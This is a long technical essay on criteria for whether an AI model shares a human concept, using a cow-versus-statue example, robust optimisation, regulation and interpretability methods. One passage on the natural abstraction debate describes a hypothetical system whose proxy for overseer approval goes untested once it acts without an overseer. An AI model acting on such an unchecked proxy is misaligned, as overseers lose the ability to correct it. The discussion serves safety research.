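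Angluin's example is the concept of one poker hand beating another. A learner might propose that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which fits the proposal but loses. Or the teacher could choose a hand that has no pair but wins because its queen beats the other hand's jack. The learner's method has to succeed whichever counterexample the teacher picks, regardless of how often such hands come up.

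A single counterexample can rule out many concepts. Suppose the learner knows that the target is one of a million concepts, and each time proposes the rule that gives every input the label most of the remaining concepts give it. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of the remaining concepts, so about 20 proposals are enough to find the target.

Exact learning differs most from Valiant's probably approximately correct learning when a concept applies to only one thing, such as a password of 20 binary digits. An exact learner that may propose only single passwords rules out just one with each wrong proposal, so it may need 1,048,575 questions. By Angluin's analysis, the number of random examples that a probably approximately correct learner needs grows only in proportion to the password's length. If the password isn't among those examples, the learner can name any other string that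 is also missing from them. Both strings are almost certainly rare, so the guess is within the allowed error, but it is wrong about the one string to which the concept applies.

The exact learner needs a teacher who can examine a complete rule and find any fault in it. Angluin concedes that this may be too much to expect of a human expert, and suggests testing the rule on random examples instead, which gives Valiant's guarantee rather than an exact one. Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that even with a perfect teacher, no efficient method can learn certain standard classes of concepts exactly by proposing rules alone.

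### Noise and the choice of attributes

Turney's measure is informative only if the attributes mean something. If the attributes of a picture are its pixels, nearly every combination is static. There are 2 to the power 10,000 possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, and a random sample of 10,000 of them will almost certainly contain no cows or statues. If the model and the person both answer "no cow" to static, the estimated agreement is 1. If the model instead marks half of the static as cows, the estimate is about 0.5. The company learns nothing about statues from either figure.

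The tester can instead describe pictures by what they show. In 1988, Angluin saw a practical difficulty with a similar idea. A program would have to produce simulated X-rays showing particular features of tumours before it could query a doctor about those features. Image generators can now draw a cow statue on the seabed on request.

The distribution doesn't have to be uniform either. Turney notes that its correlations only need to contrast with those in the training data, and considers reversing every correlation. This can be impossible with three attributes. Suppose two attributes always occur together in the training data, and a third occurs exactly when both are absent. After the reversal, the third would have to occur with each of the first two, but those two could never occur together.

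Meaningful attributes have their own problem, because the score depends on which attributes the tester chooses. With "cow-shaped" as a single attribute, the model and the person have an agreement of 0.75. If ten separate attributes replace it, such as having four legs and having a tail, and a cow shape requires all ten, the statue is one combination in 2,048. Agreement then rises above 0.9995, which is higher than on the road, although neither the model nor the person has changed. A defender of the support-wide criterion can reply that the model doesn't exactly match the person under either description, so the weights don't affect the verdict. But the choice of attributes still can, because leaving out "living" makes the two concepts the same function.

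Quine had found a related fault in an earlier proposal by Carnap, which considered every way of assigning true or false to a language's basic sentences. If "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" are both basic sentences, some assignments make both true. Turney's combinations have the same fault. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are separate attributes, their agreement under the uniform distribution is 0.5, the same as for hearts and kidneys, because the uniform distribution removes every correlation, including those that come from the meanings of words. A tester could leave out the impossible combinations, but would first need to know which ones the meanings exclude, and the measure was supposed to provide that knowledge.

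### Would any two people pass?

Two people who have agreed about every cow they have seen may still disagree about whether a mechanical cow covered in real hide is a cow. If *S* contains everything describable, that disagreement means they don't share the concept of a cow. Probably no two people share any everyday concept by that standard, so it would be odd to hold a model to it.

Quine reached a similar conclusion about stimulus meaning. Suppose a certain kind of fly accompanies rabbits, and local people can recognise it from a distance. If they saw a blurred movement in the grass with such a fly nearby, they would assent to *gavagai*, but a visiting linguist who saw the same thing would not assent to "rabbit". Quine concludes that we can't expect an exact match even for such a simple word, and that translators in practice settle for a close approximation. For "bachelor", the mismatch is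 enormous, because two English speakers who know different men will respond differently to the same faces.

Some of these mismatches shrink if the input includes more information. Quine points out that speakers respond more alike to "bachelor" if the stimulation is long enough to include what each of them has learned about their friends, which suggests that they differ in what they know about particular men rather than in what they mean by the word. He doubts that anyone can separate knowledge from meaning in general, since people who know about the flies may have absorbed that knowledge into the meaning of *gavagai*. A tester can at least give a model and a person the same information. That resolves the mismatch over "bachelor", but it doesn't help with the mechanical cow, because both people may already know everything about how it works.

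A defender can also remove from *S* any input for which the person has no settled answer. In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher*, Frazier, Goldman and colleagues (1994) studied learners who must find out both what their teacher knows and where the gaps in the teacher's knowledge are. They show that this is possible for some classes of concepts, though gaps make others harder to learn. *Malicious Omissions and Errors* distinguishes strict from nonstrict exact learning. The strict version requires the final rule to match the target everywhere, while the nonstrict version doesn't allow counterexamples from inputs that the teacher has answered with "I don't know".

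Removing the gaps doesn't help if one person is sure that the mechanical cow is a cow and the other is sure that it isn't. The defender could accept that their concepts differ slightly, since they would carry out an instruction about cows differently if a mechanical one were in the field. But they would still understand each other nearly all the time, and the natural explanation is that their concepts are close. Measuring how close requires weighting the inputs, and what counts as uniform weighting depends on how somebody happened to list the attributes.

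## The case for a stated range of conditions

The company with the cow model may want to know how the model will do in the district where every farm shop keeps a fibreglass cow by the gate, even if it doesn't need the model to agree with people about every cow anyone could describe. On a middle view, somebody names the conditions under which the model has to agree with people before testing starts, and the model passes if disagreement is low enough in the worst of those conditions.

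Each condition is an input distribution *Q*, and the named conditions form a set *U*. The stated-range criterion counts *f* and *h* as matching if

the maximum of *Q*(*f* ≠ *h*) over all *Q* in *U* ≤ *ε*

Suppose *U* contains the roads photographed so far, where 0.1 percent of pictures show a statue, and the farm-shop district, where 3 percent do. The model still gets everything right except statues, so its worst disagreement rate is 3 percent. It met the 1 percent tolerance on the original roads but fails it over *U*.

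The company doesn't have to list every possible mixture of the two, because a mixture's disagreement rate is an average of the two rates and can't exceed the district's, which is the higher one. If 30 percent of the pictures came from the district, for example, the model would disagree with people on 0.97 percent of all the pictures.

A sample can also show that this criterion is met, but it has to include more pictures. The 500 error-free pictures allowed the company to be 95 percent confident that disagreement was at most 0.6 percent for one set of roads. To establish the same limit for ten conditions at once, the company would need about 880 error-free pictures from each.

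### Two ends of one scale

If *U* contains only *P*, the stated-range criterion is the same as the distribution-weighted one. If *U* contains every distribution over a set *S* of possible inputs, some of those distributions put all their probability on a single input, so one disagreement anywhere in *S* makes the worst-case disagreement rate 100 percent. With any tolerance below 100 percent, a model then passes only if it agrees with people on every input in *S*, which is the support-wide criterion.

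To fill in the scale between them, let *U* contain every *Q* that makes no event more than *M* times as probable as *P* does, where *M* is at least 1. Suppose *P*(*f* ≠ *h*) is exactly *ε*. The worst disagreement in *U* is then

min(1, *Mε*)

or whichever of the two numbers is smaller. The proof is short. Let *D* be the set of inputs on which *f* and *h* disagree. No *Q* in *U* can give *D* a probability above *Mε*, by the definition of *U*, or above 1, since no probability can be higher.

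Some *Q* always reaches this limit. If *ε* is 0 or 1, *P* itself does. Otherwise, if *Mε* is at most 1, we can construct *Q* by multiplying the probability of each input in *D* by *M*, and that of every other input by (1 − *Mε*)/(1 − *ε*). The new probabilities add up to *Mε* + (1 − *Mε*) = 1, and no input becomes more than *M* times as probable. If *Mε* is above 1, we instead multiply the probability of each input in *D* by 1/*ε*, which is less than *M*, and give every other input a probability of zero. Then *f* and *h* disagree with probability 1.

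In the cow example, *ε* is 0.001:

| *M* | How common statues can become | Worst disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 picture in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 picture in 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 picture in 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | every picture | 100% |

According to *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), the worst case over such a set is also the average loss in the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share 1/*M* of the original population. Researchers call this average the conditional value at risk. With *M* = 10, that subpopulation is the worst 100 pictures in every 1,000. At most one of them shows a statue, so the worst case is 1 percent.

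If the disagreement rate under *P* is zero, it stays zero for every *Q* in *U*, because any *M* times zero is zero. But a rate *ε* above zero can grow to total disagreement once *M* reaches 1/*ε*. For a model that errs on one input in a million, that would take a millionfold shift. A system that searches through many candidates for the one it rates highest can produce very large shifts.

A clean test sample can't show that the rate is exactly zero, so its guarantee weakens as *M* grows. The company's limit of 0.6 percent becomes 6 percent at *M* = 10, and at *M* = 167 it passes 100 percent and rules nothing out. Inputs with zero probability under *P*, such as the statue on the seabed, still have zero probability at every *M*. Anyone who cares about those inputs has to add a condition that includes them.

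The worst case is less severe if only part of the stream can change. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a set of distributions in which a fixed share of the inputs keeps its old distribution and an adversary reweights the rest. Suppose 90 percent of the company's pictures still come from ordinary roads, and the other 10 percent can be reweighted by a factor of up to 1,000. The worst disagreement is then 0.9 × 0.1 percent plus 0.1 × 100 percent, or about 10 percent.

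### Why the conditions need names

Defining the set only by *M* just makes the company's tolerance stricter. Requiring worst-case disagreement of at most 1 percent with *M* = 10 is the same as requiring disagreement of at most 0.1 percent on the original roads.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied sets that contain every distribution within a given distance of the training distribution, for a standard family of distance measures. They proved that when answers are simply right or wrong, a model's worst-case error over such a set increases with its average error until the worst case reaches 100 percent. Ranking models by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average error, apart from ties at 100 percent.

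Judging models on named conditions can reverse their ranking. Imagine a second model that recognises statues but mislabels 1 picture in 500 because of glare, which is equally common everywhere. It has twice the first model's error rate on the original roads, and it never does better in the worst case, whatever *M* is. But in the farm-shop district it disagrees with people on 0.2 percent of pictures, compared with 3 percent for the first model. A company planning to work there should prefer the second model, but it can only find that out by including the district in its list of conditions.

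Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to reweight each input separately, which lets it pick out exactly the inputs a model gets wrong. They propose sorting inputs into categories and letting only the proportions of the categories change. The user has to supply the categories, which might be subtypes of a class, or the times and places of data collection, on the assumption that inputs from the same place will become more or less common together.

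### Training for the worst condition

Developers can also use a stated range to train a model. *Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the model's average loss under whichever distribution in *U* makes that loss highest, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data.

Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of set with simple linear classifiers. On the standard "adult" dataset, ordinary training gave an error rate of 15.3 percent, which rose to 30.4 percent in the worst case when the class proportions could shift. Training against free reweighting of individual examples made almost no difference (15.4 and 30.4 percent). Training against shifts in the class proportions cut the worst-case error to 19.1 percent but raised the ordinary error to 18.7 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the shift is, which the worst-case error doesn't reflect.

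Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the method to neural networks. They made one of their datasets, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. Bird type and background define four groups, and *U* contains every mixture of the four. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of these groups.

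A network with ordinary training labeled 97.3 percent of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0 percent for its worst combination of bird and background. A person looking at the bird would give the correct label whatever the background, so the network's concept of a waterbird is close to the human one on average but not for some of these combinations.

Naming the groups did not fix this by itself. Robust training raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 percent on Waterbirds, but accuracy stayed at 41.1 percent for the worst group in a dataset of celebrity faces. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training picture, including those in the rarest group, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. With early stopping,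 robust training reached worst-group accuracy of 86.0 percent on Waterbirds and 88.3 percent on the faces, while average accuracy fell to 93.2 and 91.8 percent.

Early stopping without the robust objective sharply reduced accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, to 6.7 percent. The improvement therefore needed both the list of groups and a limit on memorisation. It also needed a group label on every training picture, and somebody had to suspect beforehand that backgrounds were a problem.

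### An explicit reference distribution

People easily forget that somebody chose the distribution when only one is in use. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026) make that choice part of the measure in *Rashomon Alignment*. Their agreement score works like Turney's, with inputs drawn from a *reference distribution*, *Q*. They compute it once with *Q* as the distribution of the data and once with *Q* uniform over the whole input space.

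On each of 92 datasets, one study compared a decision tree grown as complex as the training data allowed with a heavily pruned one. It measured how often the two trees agreed on held-out data and on 1,000 artificial inputs drawn uniformly from the range of values in the training data. The two agreement rates tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.745. But on several datasets the trees agreed on more than 80 percent of the held-out data and less than 30 percent of the artificial inputs.

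Two models can also agree on most possible inputs but disagree on many of the actual ones. In a constructed example, a decision tree and a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) agreed on 95 percent of the input space, but their accuracy on test data differed by 12 percentage points. This means they disagreed on at least 12 percent of the test data. The disagreements lay in thin bands of the input space that contained many of the test inputs.

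This is the *Mε* result with the uniform distribution as the starting point. Disagreement of 5 percent can become 12 percent if those bands are at least 2.4 times as probable in the data as under the uniform distribution. None of the 92 datasets had high agreement under the uniform distribution but low agreement on the data. Santos and colleagues say this is because models that agree across the whole space must also agree on any sample from it. That is true of perfect agreement, but their own constructed example shows that it can fail when agreement is 95 percent.

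The study compares models with each other, and many of its artificial inputs would probably mean nothing to a person. Still, its two reference distributions are already a small stated range of conditions, and a tester could report the lower of the two scores and say which distribution produced it.

### Driving conditions

Makers of automated vehicles already have to state the range of conditions in which they intend a vehicle to drive itself, called its *operational design domain*. Under draft United Nations rules, a manufacturer must describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also make a *safety case*, a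 documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

A design domain lets a maker deal with a disagreement by excluding the conditions that produce it. The cow company could do this by refusing work in the farm-shop district. The model would still mark statues as cows, but the company would no longer be promising that it doesn't.

Regulators can narrow the range as well. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had let its cars use freeways in five American areas, and some cars drove into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit to exclude freeways. Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California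 ban*.

The cars and human drivers differed over which lanes were open to traffic. Roadworks are a familiar part of freeway driving, so this failure fell within the permitted range. The "freeway" condition covers many situations, some rarer than others, and good average performance across them can hide problems with coned-off lanes, just as good performance on country roads hid the problem with statues. A tester can make closed lanes a separate condition, but any condition broad enough to be useful will contain rarer ones.

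### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act contains a more general version of a stated range. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider specifies these in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The page defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

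The second definition matters because the first lets providers set their own range. A cow counter would hardly qualify as a high-risk system, but it shows how the definitions work together. If the company's manual restricted the model to roads without farm shops, the farm-shop district would fall outside the intended purpose. A customer might well use the model there anyway, so under the Act's approach the company would still have to consider what happens.

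According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. They must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which serve as *ε*. The thresholds must suit the intended purpose, but the article doesn't require a separate threshold for each kind of misuse. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so it is closer to the cost-weighted criterion than to a plain count of disagreements.

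These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. But the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" already has legal force elsewhere in the Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has been part of the test for whether a provider's safeguards are adequate under new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

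The scope of "reasonably foreseeable" is unclear. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from the law firm White & Case, lists the phrase among core concepts that are undefined or whose definitions raise as many questions as they answer. Two testers could agree on every measurement and still reach different verdicts because only one of them thinks a use was foreseeable.

### Conditions nobody listed

One objection is that the worst failures come from conditions nobody thought to list. If the company had never heard of cow statues, it wouldn't have listed the farm-shop district, and its model would have passed. Sagawa and colleagues knew to test backgrounds because they had built the misleading backgrounds themselves.

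A set defined by *M* gives some protection here, because nobody has to identify the groups. *DORO* (2021) points out that robust training with unknown groups needs only the size of the smallest group as a share of the population. If a group makes up at least a share *α* of the original inputs, the disagreement rate within it can't exceed *ε*/*α*. With *ε* at 0.1 percent, any group that makes up 1 percent of the pictures has a disagreement rate of at most 10 percent. But the statues make up only 0.1 percent of the pictures, so their limit is 100 percent, and there is no limit for anything absent from the original roads.

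Defenders of a stated range can reply that people can dispute a list and add to it. A resident of the farm-shop district could read the company's three-line list and see what is missing, which would be much harder with an average error rate. The support-wide criterion avoids omissions only if *S* contains everything, and then probably no model or person passes.

Regulators expect such lists to grow. The AI Act requires providers to look for further risks in data gathered after a system goes on sale. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and refine their list of hazards. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and expects operational experience to be the true test.

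Naming a condition doesn't mean a model can handle it. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the problem. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones, and the company then recalled more than 4,400 vehicles.

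Like retraining, adding conditions to the list after a failure works best when the stakes are low, because it can't help anyone the first failure harmed.

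## The case for comparing what the model computes inside

A company that could look inside its model could learn that it mistakes cow statues for cows before it made that mistake in use. An engineer who knew that the model answers "cow" whenever it detects a certain outline could predict that it would give the same answer for a statue with that outline. Carnap preferred studying a robot's blueprint to questioning the robot for a similar reason.

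On this view, a person's concept and a model's match if both answers depend on the same underlying variable, so agreement on a set of inputs, however large, is only evidence of a match. A person answers "cow" because the picture shows a living animal of a certain kind, and the model shares the person's concept if its answer also depends on the picture showing that kind of animal.

This seems to go beyond the definition of a concept as a function from inputs to answers, because two functions that agree on every input are the same function, however differently a brain and a network compute them. But nobody ever checks every input, so defenders of this view can reply that they care about the mechanism because it determines the answers to the unchecked ones.

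### Swapping a value between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account of a complicated system correctly describes how the system works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to neural networks, using a small puzzle about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise.

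The obvious way to solve the puzzle is to check whether the items in each pair match, then compare the two results. A network that gives the right answers might do this, or it might have stored a table of answers. To find out, a researcher uses an *interchange intervention*, which takes an internal value the network computed for one input (the source) and copies it into the network while it processes another (the base).

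| Run | First pair | Second pair | First pair same? | Second pair same? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | yes | no | no |
| Source | square, triangle | triangle, triangle | no | yes | no |
| Base with one value from the source | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | no (copied) | no | yes |

Suppose the researcher thinks that four neurons hold the result for the first pair. The researcher runs the network on the source and records those neurons' activations (the numbers they compute). The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the four activations with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining layers finish. The simple account predicts that the answer will change to "yes". Neither input produces that answer by itself, so a network can't pass by copying the source's final answer.

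Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to work this way. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, so they could try all 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate values and all 531,441 that replace both at once. The network matched the account every time. A network with a stored table would also answer all 81 inputs correctly, and so pass the support-wide criterion, but it would have no separate part that holds the result for the first pair. The difference would matter if somebody added a hexagon, because the table would have no entry for it.

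The cow company could use the same method to learn how its model would treat statues, without needing a picture of one. Suppose people call something a cow if it is cow-shaped and living, and the engineers think they have found the part of the model that represents "living". They use a picture of a cow as the base and one of a parked tractor as the source, and copy only that part's state from the source to the base. The model's internal state should now represent something cow-shaped that isn't alive, so by the human definition the answer should be "no cow". If the model still answers "cow", either its answer doesn't depend on whether the thing is alive, or the engineers have picked the wrong part.

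### Which swaps count

Real networks rarely match a simple account perfectly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers studying large language models aim in practice for approximate causal abstraction, and measure it by the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues define this *interchange intervention accuracy* as the probability that the network and the account give the same answer after a swap drawn from a chosen distribution. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure becomes ordinary accuracy.

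The test therefore uses the distribution-weighted criterion again, but over swaps instead of inputs. Some researchers use the largest error over all interventions instead of an average, which corresponds to the support-wide criterion. The recorded values come from running the network on real inputs, so the test covers only internal states that those inputs can produce.

An account can fit familiar inputs perfectly and fail on others. In an example adapted from Geiger and colleagues, a machine adds whole numbers, and a simplified account of it rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. The account is exact for 20 + 30. For 17 + 25, the machine returns 42, which rounds down to 40, but the account gives 10 + 20 = 30. The average error is 4.5 if every last digit is equally likely, but a researcher who tested only multiples of ten would find no error.

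### Maps that fit anything

Geiger and colleagues knew which four neurons to swap because they had built the network. In a trained network, one neuron often carries information about several things, and information about one thing is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a map to convert the activations into new variables, swap one of those variables, and convert back. They train the map to make the swaps have the effects the account predicts.

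Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm for the task. One assumption is that each layer of the network preserves all the information about the input. A powerful enough map can then compute the answer the algorithm would give and set the activations so that the network gives it too.

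They also tested this on untrained language models with random weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then picks one. With a complicated map, the untrained models matched the algorithm in 100 percent of swaps, although they couldn't do the task. With linear maps, which can only do something like rotate the activations, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained model.

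Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks sometimes store concepts nonlinearly, so restricting researchers to linear maps may not solve the problem. Researchers who limit the map strictly may miss a concept the network has, but if they loosen the limit, they may find one that isn't there. Turney's measure of agreement had a similar weakness, since its score depended on which attributes the tester chose.

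### Two pictures of one cow

One can ask which concepts any good model of the world would have to contain, instead of searching a network for a particular human concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probability to every possible observation. The agents may explain those observations with different *latent variables*, which are quantities, such as temperature, that an agent doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

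The answer involves two conditions on Alice's variable when observations come in two parts. Under *mediation*, the parts are independent once the variable's value is known. Under *redundancy*, either part alone determines the variable. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas comes close, because it can be measured from a small region of the gas, and distant regions are nearly independent once it is known.

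For an exact example, suppose a car photographs a cow twice, minutes apart. The cow is equally likely to be black or brown. Each picture shows its colour clearly, and in each its head is randomly up or down. Alice's variable is the colour. It meets the redundancy condition because we can learn the colour from either picture. It meets the mediation condition because, once we know the colour, the first picture gives us no more information about the second.

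Bob's variable records the colour and also the head's position in the first picture. The two pictures are also independent given this variable, so it meets the mediation condition, but we can't tell from the second picture where the head was in the first. To translate Bob's variable into Alice's, we ignore the head's position.

The theorem guarantees that such a translation exists whatever variable Bob uses, provided it meets the mediation condition. To see why, suppose some value of Bob's variable left the colour open, with probability *q* of black, strictly between 0 and 1. Mediation makes the pictures independent given that value, so the probability that the first shows a black cow and the second a brown one would be

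*q*(1 − *q*) > 0

But the two pictures always show the same colour. So *q* must be 0 or 1, which means that Bob's variable settles the colour.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, since nobody can recover the head's position from Alice's variable. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the whole first picture as his variable, or the whole second picture, so each picture alone must determine any variable that Alice can always recover from his.

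If "cow" names a natural latent of the scenes that people and models both predict, a model that makes the same predictions as people and has a mediating variable must represent cows in some form. This result is much stronger than agreement on 500 labels, but it also has stronger premises, because the person and the model must agree on the probability of every observation the result covers and on how to divide the observations into parts.

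### What the guarantee doesn't cover

If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so does its conclusion, with errors measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin). In Wentworth and Lorell's example, somebody tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The coin's bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that the bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

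These errors are averages over the agents' shared distribution. For most coines there is almost no uncertainty about which side will win, but for a coin very close to fair there is about one bit of uncertainty. The 0.12-bit average would therefore poorly describe the error for an agent who later met only fair coins.

A low average error can hide disagreement about statues in the same way. Suppose, as before, that cows appear in 10 of every 1,000 pictures and statues in 1, never in the same picture. One variable records whether a picture shows a cow, and another records whether it shows a cow or a statue. Knowing the second variable leaves, on average, less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the first. This error is far smaller than the one in the coin example, even though the two variables disagree about every statue.

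The theorem doesn't cover inputs with zero probability, because even the exact conditions only have to hold with probability 1. In the example of the two pictures, a black cow never turns brown, so Alice may read the colour from the first picture and Bob from the second, and they will still always agree. If a farmer dyes a black cow brown between the two pictures, the theorem places no limit on how they classify it. So although the theorem compares internal variables, its guarantee depends on *P* in much the same way as the distribution-weighted criterion, and it doesn't address concerns about inputs such as a statue on the seabed.

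### Do human concepts translate?

The theorem leaves open how many human concepts are natural latents. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts can be faithfully translated into the internal terms of a powerful AI system. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) describes this as the main disagreement between Wentworth and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the hypothesis fails badly, an AI system can't represent what its users' instructions mean, and attempts to make it follow those instructions will break down once it acts forcefully enough in new situations. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view on this roughly a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right.

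In reply, Yudkowsky divides concepts by how much they depend on the thinker. An AI system's concepts may well match ours for purely predictive matters, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in one. They will match less well for actions, and least well for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand", because easiness isn't a property of the environment and a system that doesn't experience effort may have no such concept. Yudkowsky also considers human values heavily reflective, but he suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether developers can reliably direct a system towards a concept it already has.

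One participant in the discussion answered that human values strongly affect human behaviour, so a system that predicts people well will probably represent their values explicitly. That seems right as long as there are people to predict. But another participant described a system that models the world as quantum fields and learns to predict whether a human overseer approves of its actions. Throughout training, its internal stand-in for approval matches the overseer's judgments perfectly. When the system later acts with no overseer present, it has to rely on what the overseer would have approved, which its training never tested.

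Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, objected that it isn't clear what would make the natural abstraction hypothesis true or false. Belrose would rather discuss directly how likely AI systems are to generalise in catastrophic ways, and sees no reason in their behaviour so far to expect that they will. When somebody offered OpenAI's chatbot as a counterexample, Belrose replied that OpenAI might not consider the chatbot's behaviour a fault.

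Belrose is right that a hypothesis about internal concepts matters only if its truth affects what systems do. But induction from past behaviour works best for inputs that resemble past inputs, and the dispute is about inputs that don't. The exchange about the chatbot also shows that people can't identify a bad generalisation until they decide what they want in the new case.

Researchers have found recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, inside language models. Some participants thought this had already settled the matter, but a researcher who led a paper on the features inside GPT-4 warned that such findings are easy to overrate. The paper's team had found a neuron in an older model, GPT-2, that seemed to respond to the word "stop". It was actually responding to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop", and most instances of "stop" in ordinary text didn't activate it. The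 team could have missed this by looking only at the texts that activated the neuron most strongly, because the simpler explanation fitted those.

### Which similarities count

Researchers can also compare how two models arrange a whole set of inputs. If both models place pictures of cows close together and far from pictures of tractors, their internal representations are alike in at least that respect. Some researchers think models become more alike in this way as they become more capable, but studies have reached conflicting conclusions.

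*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict largely to the studies' different criteria for similarity. One criterion compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, while another compares the distances between all the inputs. If one model's distances are the squares of the other's, every input has the same nearest neighbours in both, so the models match perfectly by the first criterion but can score lower by the second.

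The size of the test set also affects how much agreement a researcher finds. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 percent in a set of 1,000 pictures but the nearest 0.01 percent in a set of 100,000, so the larger set tests much finer distinctions. For example, a statue might be among a cow's ten nearest neighbours in a small set but not in a large one, because the large one contains more cows. One study found that the overlap between models' nearest neighbours fell sharply on larger sets, and Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the change of scale.

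A different study reported agreement in the overall structure, which it measured by linking all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length. In the pairs of vision and language models that Shi and colleagues examined, about 88 percent of the links shared by both models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly reflected local agreement.

### Stated reasons

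Asking a model why it gave an answer would be much easier. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 moral questions that people also answered. Three leading models, since superseded, matched the human majority's verdict on 88 to 89 percent of the questions but often gave different reasons for it.

In one case, somebody asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. These two reasons could lead to different judgments of an excuse like "No because this car is red", which is irrelevant but not morally wrong.

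The comparison used only five annotators, three for each question, and they differed a good deal among themselves. For the moral principles behind questions of duty, the average overlap between two annotators' choices was 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, and between an annotator's and a model's it was 0.235. Models and annotators differed more clearly in how often they chose each answer to such questions. The three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time, whereas the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 38 percent.

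Even if the model always stated the same grounds as people, that wouldn't establish that it reached its verdicts by the same mechanism, and Machidon and colleagues don't treat it as evidence that it did. A stated reason is another output, so the model may reach its verdict in one way and then choose the category that best fits a typical explanation. To find out whether the theft drives the verdict, a researcher would have to change the model's internal representation of the theft and see whether the verdict changes.

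### The person's side

Researchers can make that change in a model because they can set any of its neurons to any value. Geiger and colleagues point out that nobody has such control over a brain. An interchange intervention therefore compares the model with a written account of the person's concept, such as "cow-shaped and living". The only practical way to check that account is to ask people about cases, which somebody has to choose. Nobody may have asked, for example, about a living, cow-shaped robot covered in hide. If people would refuse to call it a cow, a model could pass every swap and still have a different concept from theirs.

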